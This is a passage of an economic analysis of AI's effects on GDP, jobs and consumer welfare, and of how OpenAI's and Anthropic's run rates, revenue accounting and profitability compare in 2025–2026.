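The lack of a clear national effect does little to weaken the investment loop. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of about $105 billion a year equals roughly 0.35% of a $30 trillion US economy, and part of it comes from abroad. Their revenue could grow several-fold before national statistics could confirm that customers were getting enough value to justify what they paid.

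### Growth from building AI and growth from using it

A data centre adds to GDP while it is being built, whether or not anyone later finds a good use for it. It adds less than it costs, because GDP counts only domestic production. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported servers, investment rises by $10 billion, imports by $6 billion and GDP by $4 billion. If the company builds an identical one the following year, GDP stays at the higher level, but the second project adds nothing to growth. Construction therefore boosts growth only while spending keeps rising.

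National accounts have no line for AI, so Soto and colleagues approximated its contribution to growth by adding up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjusting for trade. From 2025 through the first quarter of 2026, this group contributed meaningfully to growth, with software and computers contributing most. The net figure varied a lot from quarter to quarter because surges in imports of computer equipment offset much of the investment. The measure includes plenty of ordinary software and office computers, so it probably overstates what AI companies and their suppliers added.

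Gains from using AI raise GDP in a different way. Household spending on AI subscriptions counts directly. For a business, a subscription is a cost, so GDP rises only if the business then produces more or frees people and equipment to produce something elsewhere. The two kinds of growth can also be hard to separate in productivity figures, because output per hour rises when workers have more equipment, even if total factor productivity stays flat.

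The construction boom has also had costs for everyone else. Carollo and colleagues report that demand from data centres has pushed up memory chip prices, that software prices have also risen, and that the two increases together have raised overall inflation.

### Jobs

The most reassuring evidence on jobs comes from Denmark. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in 2023 and 2024 and matched their answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers said chatbots saved them about 3% of their time on average, but the records showed no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 1%. Hardly anyone was using agents at work then, so the study provides little evidence about their effects.

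It could also miss people whom firms never hired. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The declines were concentrated where AI tends to replace work rather than assist with it, and they remained when the researchers excluded technology firms. The comparison also controls for shocks that hit a whole firm, such as a drop in sales. It can't fully rule out other reasons why a firm might stop hiring junior programmers, such as having hired too many in 2021.

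New graduates seem to have had the same trouble. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among graduates with the most exposed majors. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them started in lower-paying sectors.

A report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), gave a much larger figure in November 2026. It found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million predicted by the growth trend from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report finds that the shortfall came from employers not hiring, rather than from layoffs.

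AI is only one possible cause. The report also mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, and both fit the start of the decline better, since white-collar employment began to fall only five months after ChatGPT came out. The hiring data are somewhat more consistent with AI as a cause. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but had barely changed in the economy as a whole.

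These studies make it fairly likely that AI has reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, but they don't show how much of the 1.5 million is due to AI. Missing jobs also don't measure the value of AI, because a firm may hire less either because it can already produce as much with fewer people or because it expects AI to do the work later, and only in the first case has it become more productive. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) suggests that the productivity surge could explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month while GDP grew strongly. But productivity is output divided by hours, so strong GDP growth with few new jobs is to some extent the same fact as the productivity surge.

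### Free use and consumer surplus

GDP mostly excludes the benefits people get from free chatbots. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated the value of such benefits in a 2025 article, *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*. They asked American users whether they would give up generative AI for the next month in return for a payment, and varied the amount. On average, users needed $98. Multiplying that by 12 months and about 82 million adult users gives a consumer surplus of roughly $97 billion for 2024.

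That is about 0.3% of US GDP, or nearly half the gain Acemoglu expected over a decade. The two can't simply be added, because one measures household welfare and the other measures production. The welfare figure is probably higher now, since more people use the models and the models have improved.

This estimate may still be too high. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The amount each person would pay can also exaggerate the benefit to everyone together. Acemoglu cites research on Instagram and TikTok in which users would pay for access as long as others had it, but would have preferred a world where nobody did. Some uses of chatbots may be similar. A job applicant may badly want AI to polish a cover letter because other applicants have it, even though the number of vacancies stays the same.

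Consumer surplus matters to the investment loop mainly as potential revenue, because it can't pay for chips until AI companies collect some of it through subscriptions or advertising.

### The productivity J-curve

People who think AI is economically valuable often say that the gains exist but have not had time to appear. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. A new technology raises productivity only after firms have reorganised around it, and statisticians count most of that effort as a cost rather than an investment.

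Suppose a firm of 100 people takes ten of them off their normal work for a year to redesign its ordering system around AI. Sales and measured productivity both fall by 10%, although the ten have built something valuable. The next year all 100 are back at their usual jobs and sell 20% more than the firm did originally. Measured productivity has gone from 100 to 90 to 120, which understates the firm's performance in the first year and overstates its improvement in the second.

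History offers some support for expecting a delay. American cities had central power stations in the 1880s, but many factories at first just swapped a steam engine for an electric motor and kept the old layout of shafts and belts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that draws on the economic historian Paul David, dates the end of the transition to the 1940s. Computers were also slow to raise productivity. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (Fortune, 2026). US productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s. But people choose electricity and computers as comparisons because both eventually raised productivity, and many other technologies with disappointing early results never produced large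 gains.

Stated loosely, the J-curve can't be refuted, because it predicts flat productivity at first, which is also what we would see if AI were useless. Acemoglu cites a model in which the flat period lasts at least 20 years for digital technologies, so a defender could still attribute flat productivity to the J-curve in the 2040s.

But researchers can already check whether the hidden investment is large enough for the theory to hold. To conceal a 1% gain in a $30 trillion economy, firms would need to have raised their unrecorded spending on reorganisation by about $300 billion a year, and much of that would show up in training budgets, consultants' fees and the hours staff spend on internal projects. The light use that Yotzov and colleagues found suggests a simpler explanation, that most firms had barely started to reorganise and so weren't in the dip of a J-curve.

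Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports Brynjolfsson's view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 and that the economy is moving into the "harvest phase" of the curve. Data could contradict this fairly soon, because if he is right, the lead of the most exposed industries should widen over the next few years. If it doesn't, he could argue that the harvest is still to come only by giving up the claim that it began in 2025.

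Firm-level records would give the most decisive test. Researchers could compare price-adjusted output per hour at firms that reorganised around AI between 2023 and 2025 with that at similar firms that started later. If the early firms had finished most of their reorganisation by 2029 and were still no more productive than the late ones, the J-curve explanation would be wrong for those firms. Its defenders could reply that firms have to reorganise again for each new generation of models, but then the early firms' spending on reorganisation should still be high.

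## What customers pay the leading AI companies

Firms are paying more and more for AI, although most can't yet show that it has made them more productive. You and Bye estimate that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in under eight months of 2026. It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, whereas technology companies with over $1 billion in revenue rarely double it in a year.

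### The record since 2023

Unlike a run rate, recognised revenue counts only what a company has earned in a period under standard accounting rules. Anthropic made its figures public in October 2026, when it filed its prospectus (an S-1). OpenAI is still privately held and doesn't publish full accounts. Annual recurring revenue should mean sales that are likely to repeat because of subscriptions or contracts, but people use the term loosely. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, used both "recurring revenue" and "run rate" for the same OpenAI figure.

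The two companies also seem to calculate run rates differently. Anthropic's is typically the latest month's revenue times 12, according to Willison (2026). Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that OpenAI adds its income from active subscriptions to a year's worth of usage revenue, projected from recent data.

All amounts in this table are in billions of dollars.

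| Date | OpenAI, run rate | Anthropic, run rate | Anthropic, recognised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 2 | 0.09 | |
| End of 2024 | 6 | 1 | |
| July–August 2025 | 13 | 4 | |
| End of 2025 | over 20 | 9 | 4.6 (all of 2025) |
| April 2026 | 24 | 30 | 4.7 (January–March) |
| May 2026 | | 47 | |
| July–August 2026 | over 40 | 65 | 11.6 (April–June) |
| Late September 2026 | 50, first reported as nearly 70 of recurring revenue | 71 | 17.0 (July–September) |
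| End of October 2026 | | 81 | |
| End of November 2026 | 50 | | |

OpenAI published its own year-end figures. Anthropic's January 2024 figure comes from InterCapital, and its July 2025 figure from The Next Web. Anthropic itself announced its run rates for April and May 2026. The $65 billion figure comes from Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), and the last two come from the company's filing, as reported in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026). The latest quarterly revenue comes from an amended, unaudited version of the prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

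Anthropic's run rates are consistent with the revenue in its accounts. Third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion works out to $67.8 billion a year, which is between the run rates of $65 billion at the end of July and $71 billion in late September. Second-quarter revenue works out to $46 billion a year, close to the $47 billion run rate the company announced in May.

The accounts also show a slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%. Collins (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, notes that this was the first quarter in which Anthropic added less revenue than in the quarter before ($5.4 billion, down from $6.8 billion). The run rate then jumped by $10 billion in about a month, so the slowdown may have been brief.

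### How a run rate misleads

A hypothetical company has revenue of $1 billion in January, and its sales grow by 10% a month. In December its revenue is $2.85 billion and it announces an annual run rate of $34.2 billion, although its revenue for the year was only $21.4 billion. Its revenue the following year will depend on how much its customers buy.

| Monthly sales in the second year | Run rate at the start | Revenue in the second year | Growth over the first year |
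|---|---|---|---|
| Keep rising 10% a month | $34.2 billion | $67.1 billion | 214% |
| Stay flat | $34.2 billion | $34.2 billion | 60% |
| Fall 5% a month | $34.2 billion | $24.9 billion | 17% |

The December run rate is the same in every row, so it isn't enough to tell a boom from a stall. A company whose sales have stopped growing can still report 60% growth in annual revenue, and one whose customers are leaving can report 17%. A stall shows up soonest in a series of run rates, provided the company calculates them the same way each time.

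The gaps between run rate and annual revenue at real companies are larger than in the invented example. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of about $9 billion, nearly twice its revenue for that year. *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, 董's Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting in October 2026, puts OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue at about $35 billion, half the run rate the company was forecasting for the end of the year. If OpenAI's sales stayed at $50 billion a year throughout 2027, it could still report revenue growth of about 43% over 2026.

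### Where OpenAI's $20 billion went

On September 29, 2026, Mills reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later the reported figure was $50 billion, though OpenAI hadn't lost any sales. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic account for sales through cloud providers differently, and that the $70 billion figure came from an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method.

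Suppose a customer buys $100 of AI through a cloud provider that keeps $20 (an invented split). Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense. OpenAI, on certain partner sales, records $80 of revenue. Each company keeps $80, and both methods comply with US accounting rules. The choice depends on whether the AI company or the cloud provider controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the service.

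Investors wanted a figure for OpenAI that they could compare with Anthropic's, so OpenAI's number was "grossed up" to include the partners' share. OpenAI had earlier criticized this way of counting. In April, Gizmodo reported on a leaked memo in which an OpenAI executive argued that Anthropic's $30 billion run rate was about $8 billion too high, partly because it included money that belonged to Google and Amazon.

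No one outside the companies can convert the figures exactly, and 董 reports that investors who tried gave up for lack of information. But a rough range is possible. If partners keep as large a share of Anthropic's revenue as OpenAI alleged, the $81 billion run rate falls to about $59 billion. 董 also links to a report that 47% of Anthropic's revenue depends on Amazon and Google, with 16 cents of each dollar going to partners. That would leave $68 billion if partners take this share of all revenue, and about $75 billion if they take it only on sales through Amazon and Google. All three estimates are above OpenAI's $50 billion.

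You and Bye's $105 billion therefore combines a gross figure with what seems to be a net one. Mixing the two affects the total more than its growth rate, as long as each company keeps using the same method and partners' share of sales doesn't change much.

OpenAI also expected its run rate, without any grossing up, to reach about $70 billion by the end of the year, which added to the confusion over the $70 billion figure. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares Anthropic's current $81 billion with OpenAI's year-end forecast, which makes the two companies look closer than they were.

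### A flat autumn at OpenAI

OpenAI fell behind the pace needed to reach a $70 billion run rate. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that the run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged for two months and about 20% below plan. That shortfall implies a target of roughly $62 billion for that date, about what steady growth from $50 billion to $70 billion over the quarter would have produced.

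*OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (Faisal, 2026) reports that consumers and businesses both spent less than OpenAI expected in October and November. Its sources mainly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, but that can explain only part of the shortfall, because sales were already flat in October and the model came out in November.

Some of the missing growth probably went to competitors. During the summer Anthropic had been the one to struggle, and Mowshowitz puts this down to users' dislike of Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 at a time when OpenAI's Astra model was impressive. In October the positions reversed. The combined total was much steadier than either company's sales:

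| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2026 | $40 billion | $65 billion | $105 billion |
| Late September | $50 billion | $71 billion | $121 billion |
| End of October | about $50 billion | $81 billion | about $131 billion |

One company's revenue is therefore a poor guide to demand for frontier AI, since its growth in a good quarter may come largely from customers who left a rival. Even the combined total leaves out Google, whose new Neon model is gaining market share, according to Forlini. Growth in the total has also slowed, to about 25% in these three months from 250% in the previous seven or eight.

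Customers have been switching between AI companies for years. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, in which Anthropic's share of businesses' spending on models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025.

### Lower prices and higher usage

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have been about $600 million higher without contractual discounts and price cuts on new models, according to its filing. At the old prices, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. The reductions probably cost Anthropic less than that, because lower prices led some customers to use more AI.

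Larger price cuts can outweigh growth in usage. After an 80% cut, like the one OpenAI made to GPT-5.6 Luna, customers have to use five times as much of the model to keep revenue level. If they use three times as much, revenue from the model falls by 40% even though they are getting far more work out of it. Usage of OpenAI's models could therefore have grown somewhat in the autumn even though its revenue was flat.

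Anthropic and OpenAI seem to compete on price mostly in private negotiations. Parekh finds that the two companies' top models have the same list price. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic is strict about discounts once a customer has used up what it bought, and that OpenAI has tried to win business by being more flexible.

### Who the customers are

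Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. Business customers who pay by usage brought in $13.1 billion of its first-half revenue, or about 80%, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Over the twelve months to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000, more than 1,900 spent at least $1 million, and about 250 spent at least $10 million.

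Coding is the largest identifiable use, though nobody has published a full breakdown. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* names Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as the main driver of growth and puts its run rate above $2.5 billion in February 2026. Anthropic's total run rate was then between $9 billion and $30 billion, so Claude Code brought in about 8% to 28% of it. Coding as a whole must account for more, because many programmers use Claude through other companies' products. The surge may have been set off by models crossing a threshold in coding ability, which You and Bye date to around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Businesses also pay Anthropic for help with other work, such as accounting, but there are no comparable figures for it.

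Some of the largest customers are AI companies themselves. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports that two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, or about $550 million. Investors have guessed that they are Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding products that resell access to models. Both also offer competitors' models, so they could shift their users' work elsewhere fairly quickly.

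Reselling also makes it harder to tell whose money is paying for the AI. Suppose a start-up charges programmers $100 a month for a coding tool and pays Anthropic $130 for the models behind it, and its investors cover the difference. Anthropic records $130 of revenue, but the programmers have shown only that they would pay $100. If the start-up had to raise its price to $130, some of them would leave. In one year, 24% of revenue depended on the pricing decisions of the two big customers. That figure isn't an estimate of the subsidy, since most of the revenue could come from users who pay the full cost.

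OpenAI depends more on consumers. Mills reported in September that OpenAI had added more consumer revenue in the third quarter than in all of 2025, and that its business revenue had more than doubled since July. These growth figures may not match OpenAI's internal figures if they also come from the grossed-up accounts. Landymore puts total revenue growth between the second and third quarters at 50%, while Mills puts it at more than 70%. OpenAI is also building up advertising and cybersecurity products.

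### How easily the revenue could disappear

Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or cancel with little or no notice. At the end of June 2026, the company had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future sales, less than its revenue in the previous three months. It has been offering lower prices to businesses that commit to minimum spending over several years. It has good reason to want these deals, because its commitments to buy computing power last much longer than its customers' commitments to buy AI.

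Customers who could have left have mostly stayed and spent more. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, so customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total, even after subtracting those who left. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If the 900% applies to quarterly revenue, those customers supplied about $12.4 billion of the $17.0 billion a year later. Most of the growth would then have come from existing customers giving the models more work. However, a few very large customers could account for much of it, and a customer that has increased its spending ninefold in a year could also cut back sharply.

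### What payment shows about usefulness

A business that pays for AI expects it to be worth the price. Its spending is better evidence of AI's value than a favourable survey answer, because the business loses money if it is wrong. But buyers can be wrong for a long time. The developers in METR's first trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, and a manager who trusted their reports would have kept paying for it.

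Trial budgets can inflate run rates. Suppose a bank spends $2 million evenly over two months on a trial of an AI agent. During those months, the supplier's run rate is $12 million higher, six times what the bank will pay in total if the trial fails. When thousands of companies are running trials at once, the combined run rate can look healthy until the trials end.

Failed trials can't easily explain why existing customers spend nine times as much, but companies can expand their use of AI before measuring the results. The software company that He and colleagues studied increased its Claude Code spending per developer about twentyfold in nine months, without clear evidence of what the extra code was worth.

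Fear of falling behind could also lead companies to pay for AI that doesn't benefit them. Whether that money is wasted depends on how they use the AI. Two rival law firms might each buy it because they fear the other will. If it makes both firms faster and competition forces them to pass on the savings, neither earns more, but their clients get cheaper legal advice. If both buy it to impress clients and then hardly use it, only the supplier gains. The second case matters less for Anthropic because, with usage-based pricing, a firm that hardly uses the AI pays very little. But employees could still use a lot of AI on work that isn't worth doing.

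Anthropic's revenue is fragile because customers can leave at any time, but this also makes it better evidence of the product's current value to them, since they decide each month whether to keep paying. Revenue from a five-year contract would only show what the customer expected when it signed. Customers' switching between OpenAI and Anthropic also suggests that they care which model works better for them and aren't just buying anything labeled "AI".

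Most of the big increases in spending are less than a year old, so many of the businesses behind them have not yet reviewed their budgets with a full year of results. Anthropic's retention figure for late 2027 will therefore be more informative than the current one. If customers who bought heavily in 2026 are still spending as much by then, when they have had time to measure the results and are free to leave, trial budgets will no longer be a good explanation. A fall would be harder to interpret, because retention measured in dollars also drops when prices do.

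## Whether selling frontier models is profitable

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic nearly broke even, with an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion. OpenAI probably lost more than $10 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.1 billion. Both companies have reported much bigger losses than these because of how accountants treat rising share values. Both would look far more profitable if they stopped developing new models.

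### From revenue to profit

The computing power a model uses to produce answers is an AI company's main direct cost. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates OpenAI's costs while GPT-5 was its leading model, from August 7 to December 11, 2025. The figures cover everything OpenAI sold in that period, because public reporting doesn't separate one model's revenue from another's.

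| August 7 to December 11, 2025 | Amount ($ billion) | Left over ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Computing power and other IT for serving users | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Staff, excluding research | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Sales and marketing | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The gross margin was about 30%, compared with 60% to 80% at a typical software company. After the other running costs, OpenAI roughly broke even, but the estimate is uncertain, with a 90% interval for this margin of −30% to 10%. OpenAI had also agreed to give Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, which would have pushed it into a loss.

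The table leaves out research and development, which includes researchers' pay, experiments and the training of new models. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent $15 billion on this in 2025, more than its revenue for the year.

Gross margins at OpenAI and Anthropic aren't directly comparable because, as Mills described, the two companies record sales through cloud providers differently. If a provider keeps $20 of a $100 sale and serving the customer costs another $40, either company is left with $40. That is a 50% gross margin for OpenAI, which records $80 in revenue, and a 40% margin for Anthropic, which records $100, assuming Anthropic counts the provider's cut as a direct cost.

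### Can each model pay for itself?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, argue that a company can lose money every year even if each of its models is profitable. Suppose a model costs $100 million to develop and earns $200 million the following year, after subtracting the cost of serving customers. If the company also spends $1 billion that year developing a successor, it loses $800 million for the year, even though the first model earned twice its development cost.

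| Year | Earned by the current model ($ million) | Spent on the next model ($ million) | Company's result ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| 2 | 200 | 1,000 | −800 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 10,000 | −8,000 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

This company turns a profit in year 4 because its development spending levels off. Each dollar of development brings in two dollars the following year, so the company makes money in any year when it spends less than twice what it spent on development the year before.

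Actual spending has grown much faster than that. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that spending on computing power, including the cost of serving customers, is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If development spending alone grew fourfold a year, each dollar of it would have to earn four dollars the next year for the company to break even.

The argument also holds only if each model stays competitive long enough to recover its cost. If the models in the example earn their money evenly over a year, each takes six months to do so. A model that loses its customers to a rival after four months earns only two-thirds of what it cost.

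Meeting one of these requirements makes the other harder to meet. A company that slows its spending while its rivals don't will soon have a worse model, and its customers can leave. If chip shortages or nervous investors slowed spending at every company at once, their models could become more alike, and competition might push prices down towards the cost of serving the models. Sevilla and colleagues reply that industries with only a few sellers are often very profitable. Companies might also settle into different niches or make it harder for customers to switch.

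### GPT-5's short life

Sevilla and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-5 and found that the model didn't recover its development cost. They counted only OpenAI's research and development spending between the release of its o3 model in April 2025 and GPT-5's launch in August, which was about $5 billion. Gross profit while GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model was about $2 billion. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed about ten months to recover the cost, but OpenAI replaced it after four, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three.

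Free users don't explain the shortfall. They accounted for 40% to 50% of OpenAI's serving costs in 2025, and without that expense gross profit would have been just under $4 billion, still less than $5 billion.

The $5 billion figure is harder to defend because nobody can say exactly which research belongs to which model. It leaves out earlier work that GPT-5 relied on, but includes some work that will also have helped later models. A company whose research pays off over several generations could be a good investment even if no single model earns back the money spent just before its launch.

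### Anthropic's first profitable quarter

Anthropic's accounts provide a newer test of profitability. Amounts are in billions of dollars. The first-quarter costs and profit or loss come from subtracting later quarters from the totals for longer periods.

| 2026 | Revenue | Computing power and infrastructure | All other operating costs | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 4.7 | 3.4 | 3.0 | −1.7 |
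| April–June | 11.6 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| July–September | 17.0 | 9.9 | 7.7 | −0.6 |

The second quarter was Anthropic's only profitable one in the past seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Lorica's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) points out that the quarter's costs included training, so customers of the current models also paid for the development of the next ones. This is a better result than Amodei's argument requires. Anthropic made a profit because its revenue grew by 144% while its spending on computing power grew by about 64%. Computing power took 48 cents of each dollar of revenue, less than the projected 56 cents reported by Quartz (2026).

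In the third quarter, revenue grew by 47% and spending on computing power by 78%. Anthropic mainly blamed $5.0 billion of computing power it had rented at short notice, which cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It didn't give the difference in price, but if it had paid 11% less for the short-notice capacity, that would have been enough to eliminate the operating loss.

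The other cause was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The company's preferred measure, adjusted operating margin, excludes such charges and stock-based pay. Nolan reports that it fell from 19% to 15%. Excluding the donations is reasonable when judging model sales as a business, but stock-based pay is a normal cost of employing researchers, who would want more cash if they didn't get shares.

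The accounts don't give a gross margin, because they combine the cost of computing power for serving customers with the cost of computing power for research. Even if all $9.9 billion spent on computing power in the third quarter had gone to serving customers, 42% of revenue would have been left before cloud partners' fees and other direct costs. If only 40% of that spending went to serving customers, the share that Sevilla and colleagues assume for OpenAI, 77% of revenue would have been left.

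### The $42 billion loss

*'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $42 billion in 2025, about nine times its revenue. Of that loss, $34 billion was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes Anthropic had sold to raise money. The notes convert into shares, so they became more valuable as the company did.

Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that converts into a fixed number of shares, worth $1 billion at the time. If the share price then triples, the company owes the investor shares worth $3 billion and records a $2 billion loss without paying out any cash. Anthropic's charge was large because investors had become more optimistic about the company, whose valuation tripled from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $183 billion in September. Existing shareholders bear a cost because they end up owning a smaller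 part of the company, but it isn't a cost of making or selling models.

The other $8 billion or so is closer to what the business lost, though some of that may also have come from outside its operations. Epoch AI reports that in December 2025 Anthropic projected, in its optimistic case, a loss of $5.2 billion for the year before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. By either figure, it spent more than two dollars for each dollar of revenue in 2025.

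The gap between the two kinds of loss widened in 2026. Sacra (2026), a company that researches private firms, reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months, of which $94.3 billion came from changes in the value of its notes and similar instruments. Over the same period, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

*AI Models Are the New Rebar* gives OpenAI's headline loss for the first half of 2025 as $13.5 billion, but roughly half of that reportedly came from revaluing investors' rights to convert their stakes. The rest still exceeds OpenAI's revenue for those six months.

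### What pushes margins down

OpenAI's gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, as the cost of running its models quadrupled to $8.4 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic have also both missed their own gross margin forecasts (Muppidi, *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts*).

Open-weight models are one source of pressure. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable chips can run it and sell access. Competition between these sellers keeps prices low. The best open-weight models are some months behind the frontier. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* compares Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-35B, at $0.10 per million input tokens (fragments of text that the model reads), with Claude Sonnet 4.5, at $3.00. The cheaper model matched Claude on selected benchmarks, but these may not cover the work that a given customer needs.

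Some of Anthropic's customers have started building on open-weight models. Cursor, probably one of Anthropic's largest customers in 2025, based its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. American companies host Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 on servers in the United States and promise not to keep customers' data, which removes one common objection to Chinese models.

Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that businesses were complaining about their AI bills in June. One executive called the risk of customers moving to cheaper models "existential", and a consultant said a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47% the next quarter, so any shift to cheaper models was too small to stop its growth.

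The price of a given level of AI capability falls by a median of about 50-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*. This needn't hurt a company's gross margin if the cost of running its models falls just as quickly. But the company also has to earn back what it spent developing a model, and it has only a few months to do so before others can sell something similar for much less.

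Longer reasoning raises costs too. If the cost per token halves but a new model writes five times as many tokens per problem, each answer costs 2.5 times as much to produce. Customers who pay by the token cover the increase, but free users and flat-rate subscribers don't. OpenAI is more exposed because it has so many free users, who cost it about $4 billion in 2025. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that advertising could bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year, or between half and nearly four times that cost.

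A fall in demand would also hurt Anthropic's margins more than those of most software companies. Kahn stresses that Anthropic has committed to paying for computing power years ahead and can't cut that cost when customers leave.

### What holds margins up

Many customers will pay much more for the best model than for one that is nearly as good. Sacra lists Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens, 2.5 times the price of Opus 5.5 and five times that of Sonnet 5.5. Azhar found that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, so each new model can earn a great deal, but only for a short time.

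Cheap models can process more tokens than expensive ones and still bring in less revenue. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, OpenAI's heavily discounted GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens processed in one week of August 2026, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Anthropic's total revenue was well above OpenAI's at the time. OpenRouter handles only part of the market, and its token counts don't measure spending.

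Running the models is also getting cheaper. Companies can cut the cost by using better chips, reusing earlier calculations, or training models to finish a task in fewer tokens. One investor told Axios in August that Anthropic had been much more efficient with tokens than OpenAI, but that OpenAI had since closed some of the gap. Using fewer tokens has a mixed effect on profit. It frees computing power, but customers who pay by the token also pay less for each task unless the price per token rises.

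A shortage of computing power helps sellers keep prices up. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending on data centres wasn't meeting demand, and a company that can't serve all its customers has little reason to offer discounts. But the shortage also raises costs for AI companies that have to rent more capacity in a hurry, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, so it benefits companies that secured their capacity early.

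### Are customers paying less than the cost?

Many sceptics think AI sells so well because investors subsidise its price. *Why everybody is losing money on AI* (Where's Your Ed At, 2025) argued that every company in generative AI was unprofitable, that running the models wasn't getting cheaper, and that the gross margins OpenAI had leaked weren't trustworthy.

Anthropic was certainly losing money in 2024, when it spent $1.94 on computing power for every dollar of revenue, according to *Revenue per megawatt*. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that in the last quarter of 2025 the company still collected slightly less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing power. But that spending included training future models as well as serving customers.

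In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned $26.3 billion from customers who pay by usage and spent $18.8 billion on computing power for all purposes, including training. Even if cloud partners took 16% of that revenue, Anthropic would have about $22 billion left, still more than it spent on computing. It made a loss after all operating costs, but would have broken even if its prices had been 4% higher and its customers had bought as much as before.

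Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion. Its operations and investments have therefore used up only about $10 billion of investors' money since its founding, less than it now earns in two months.

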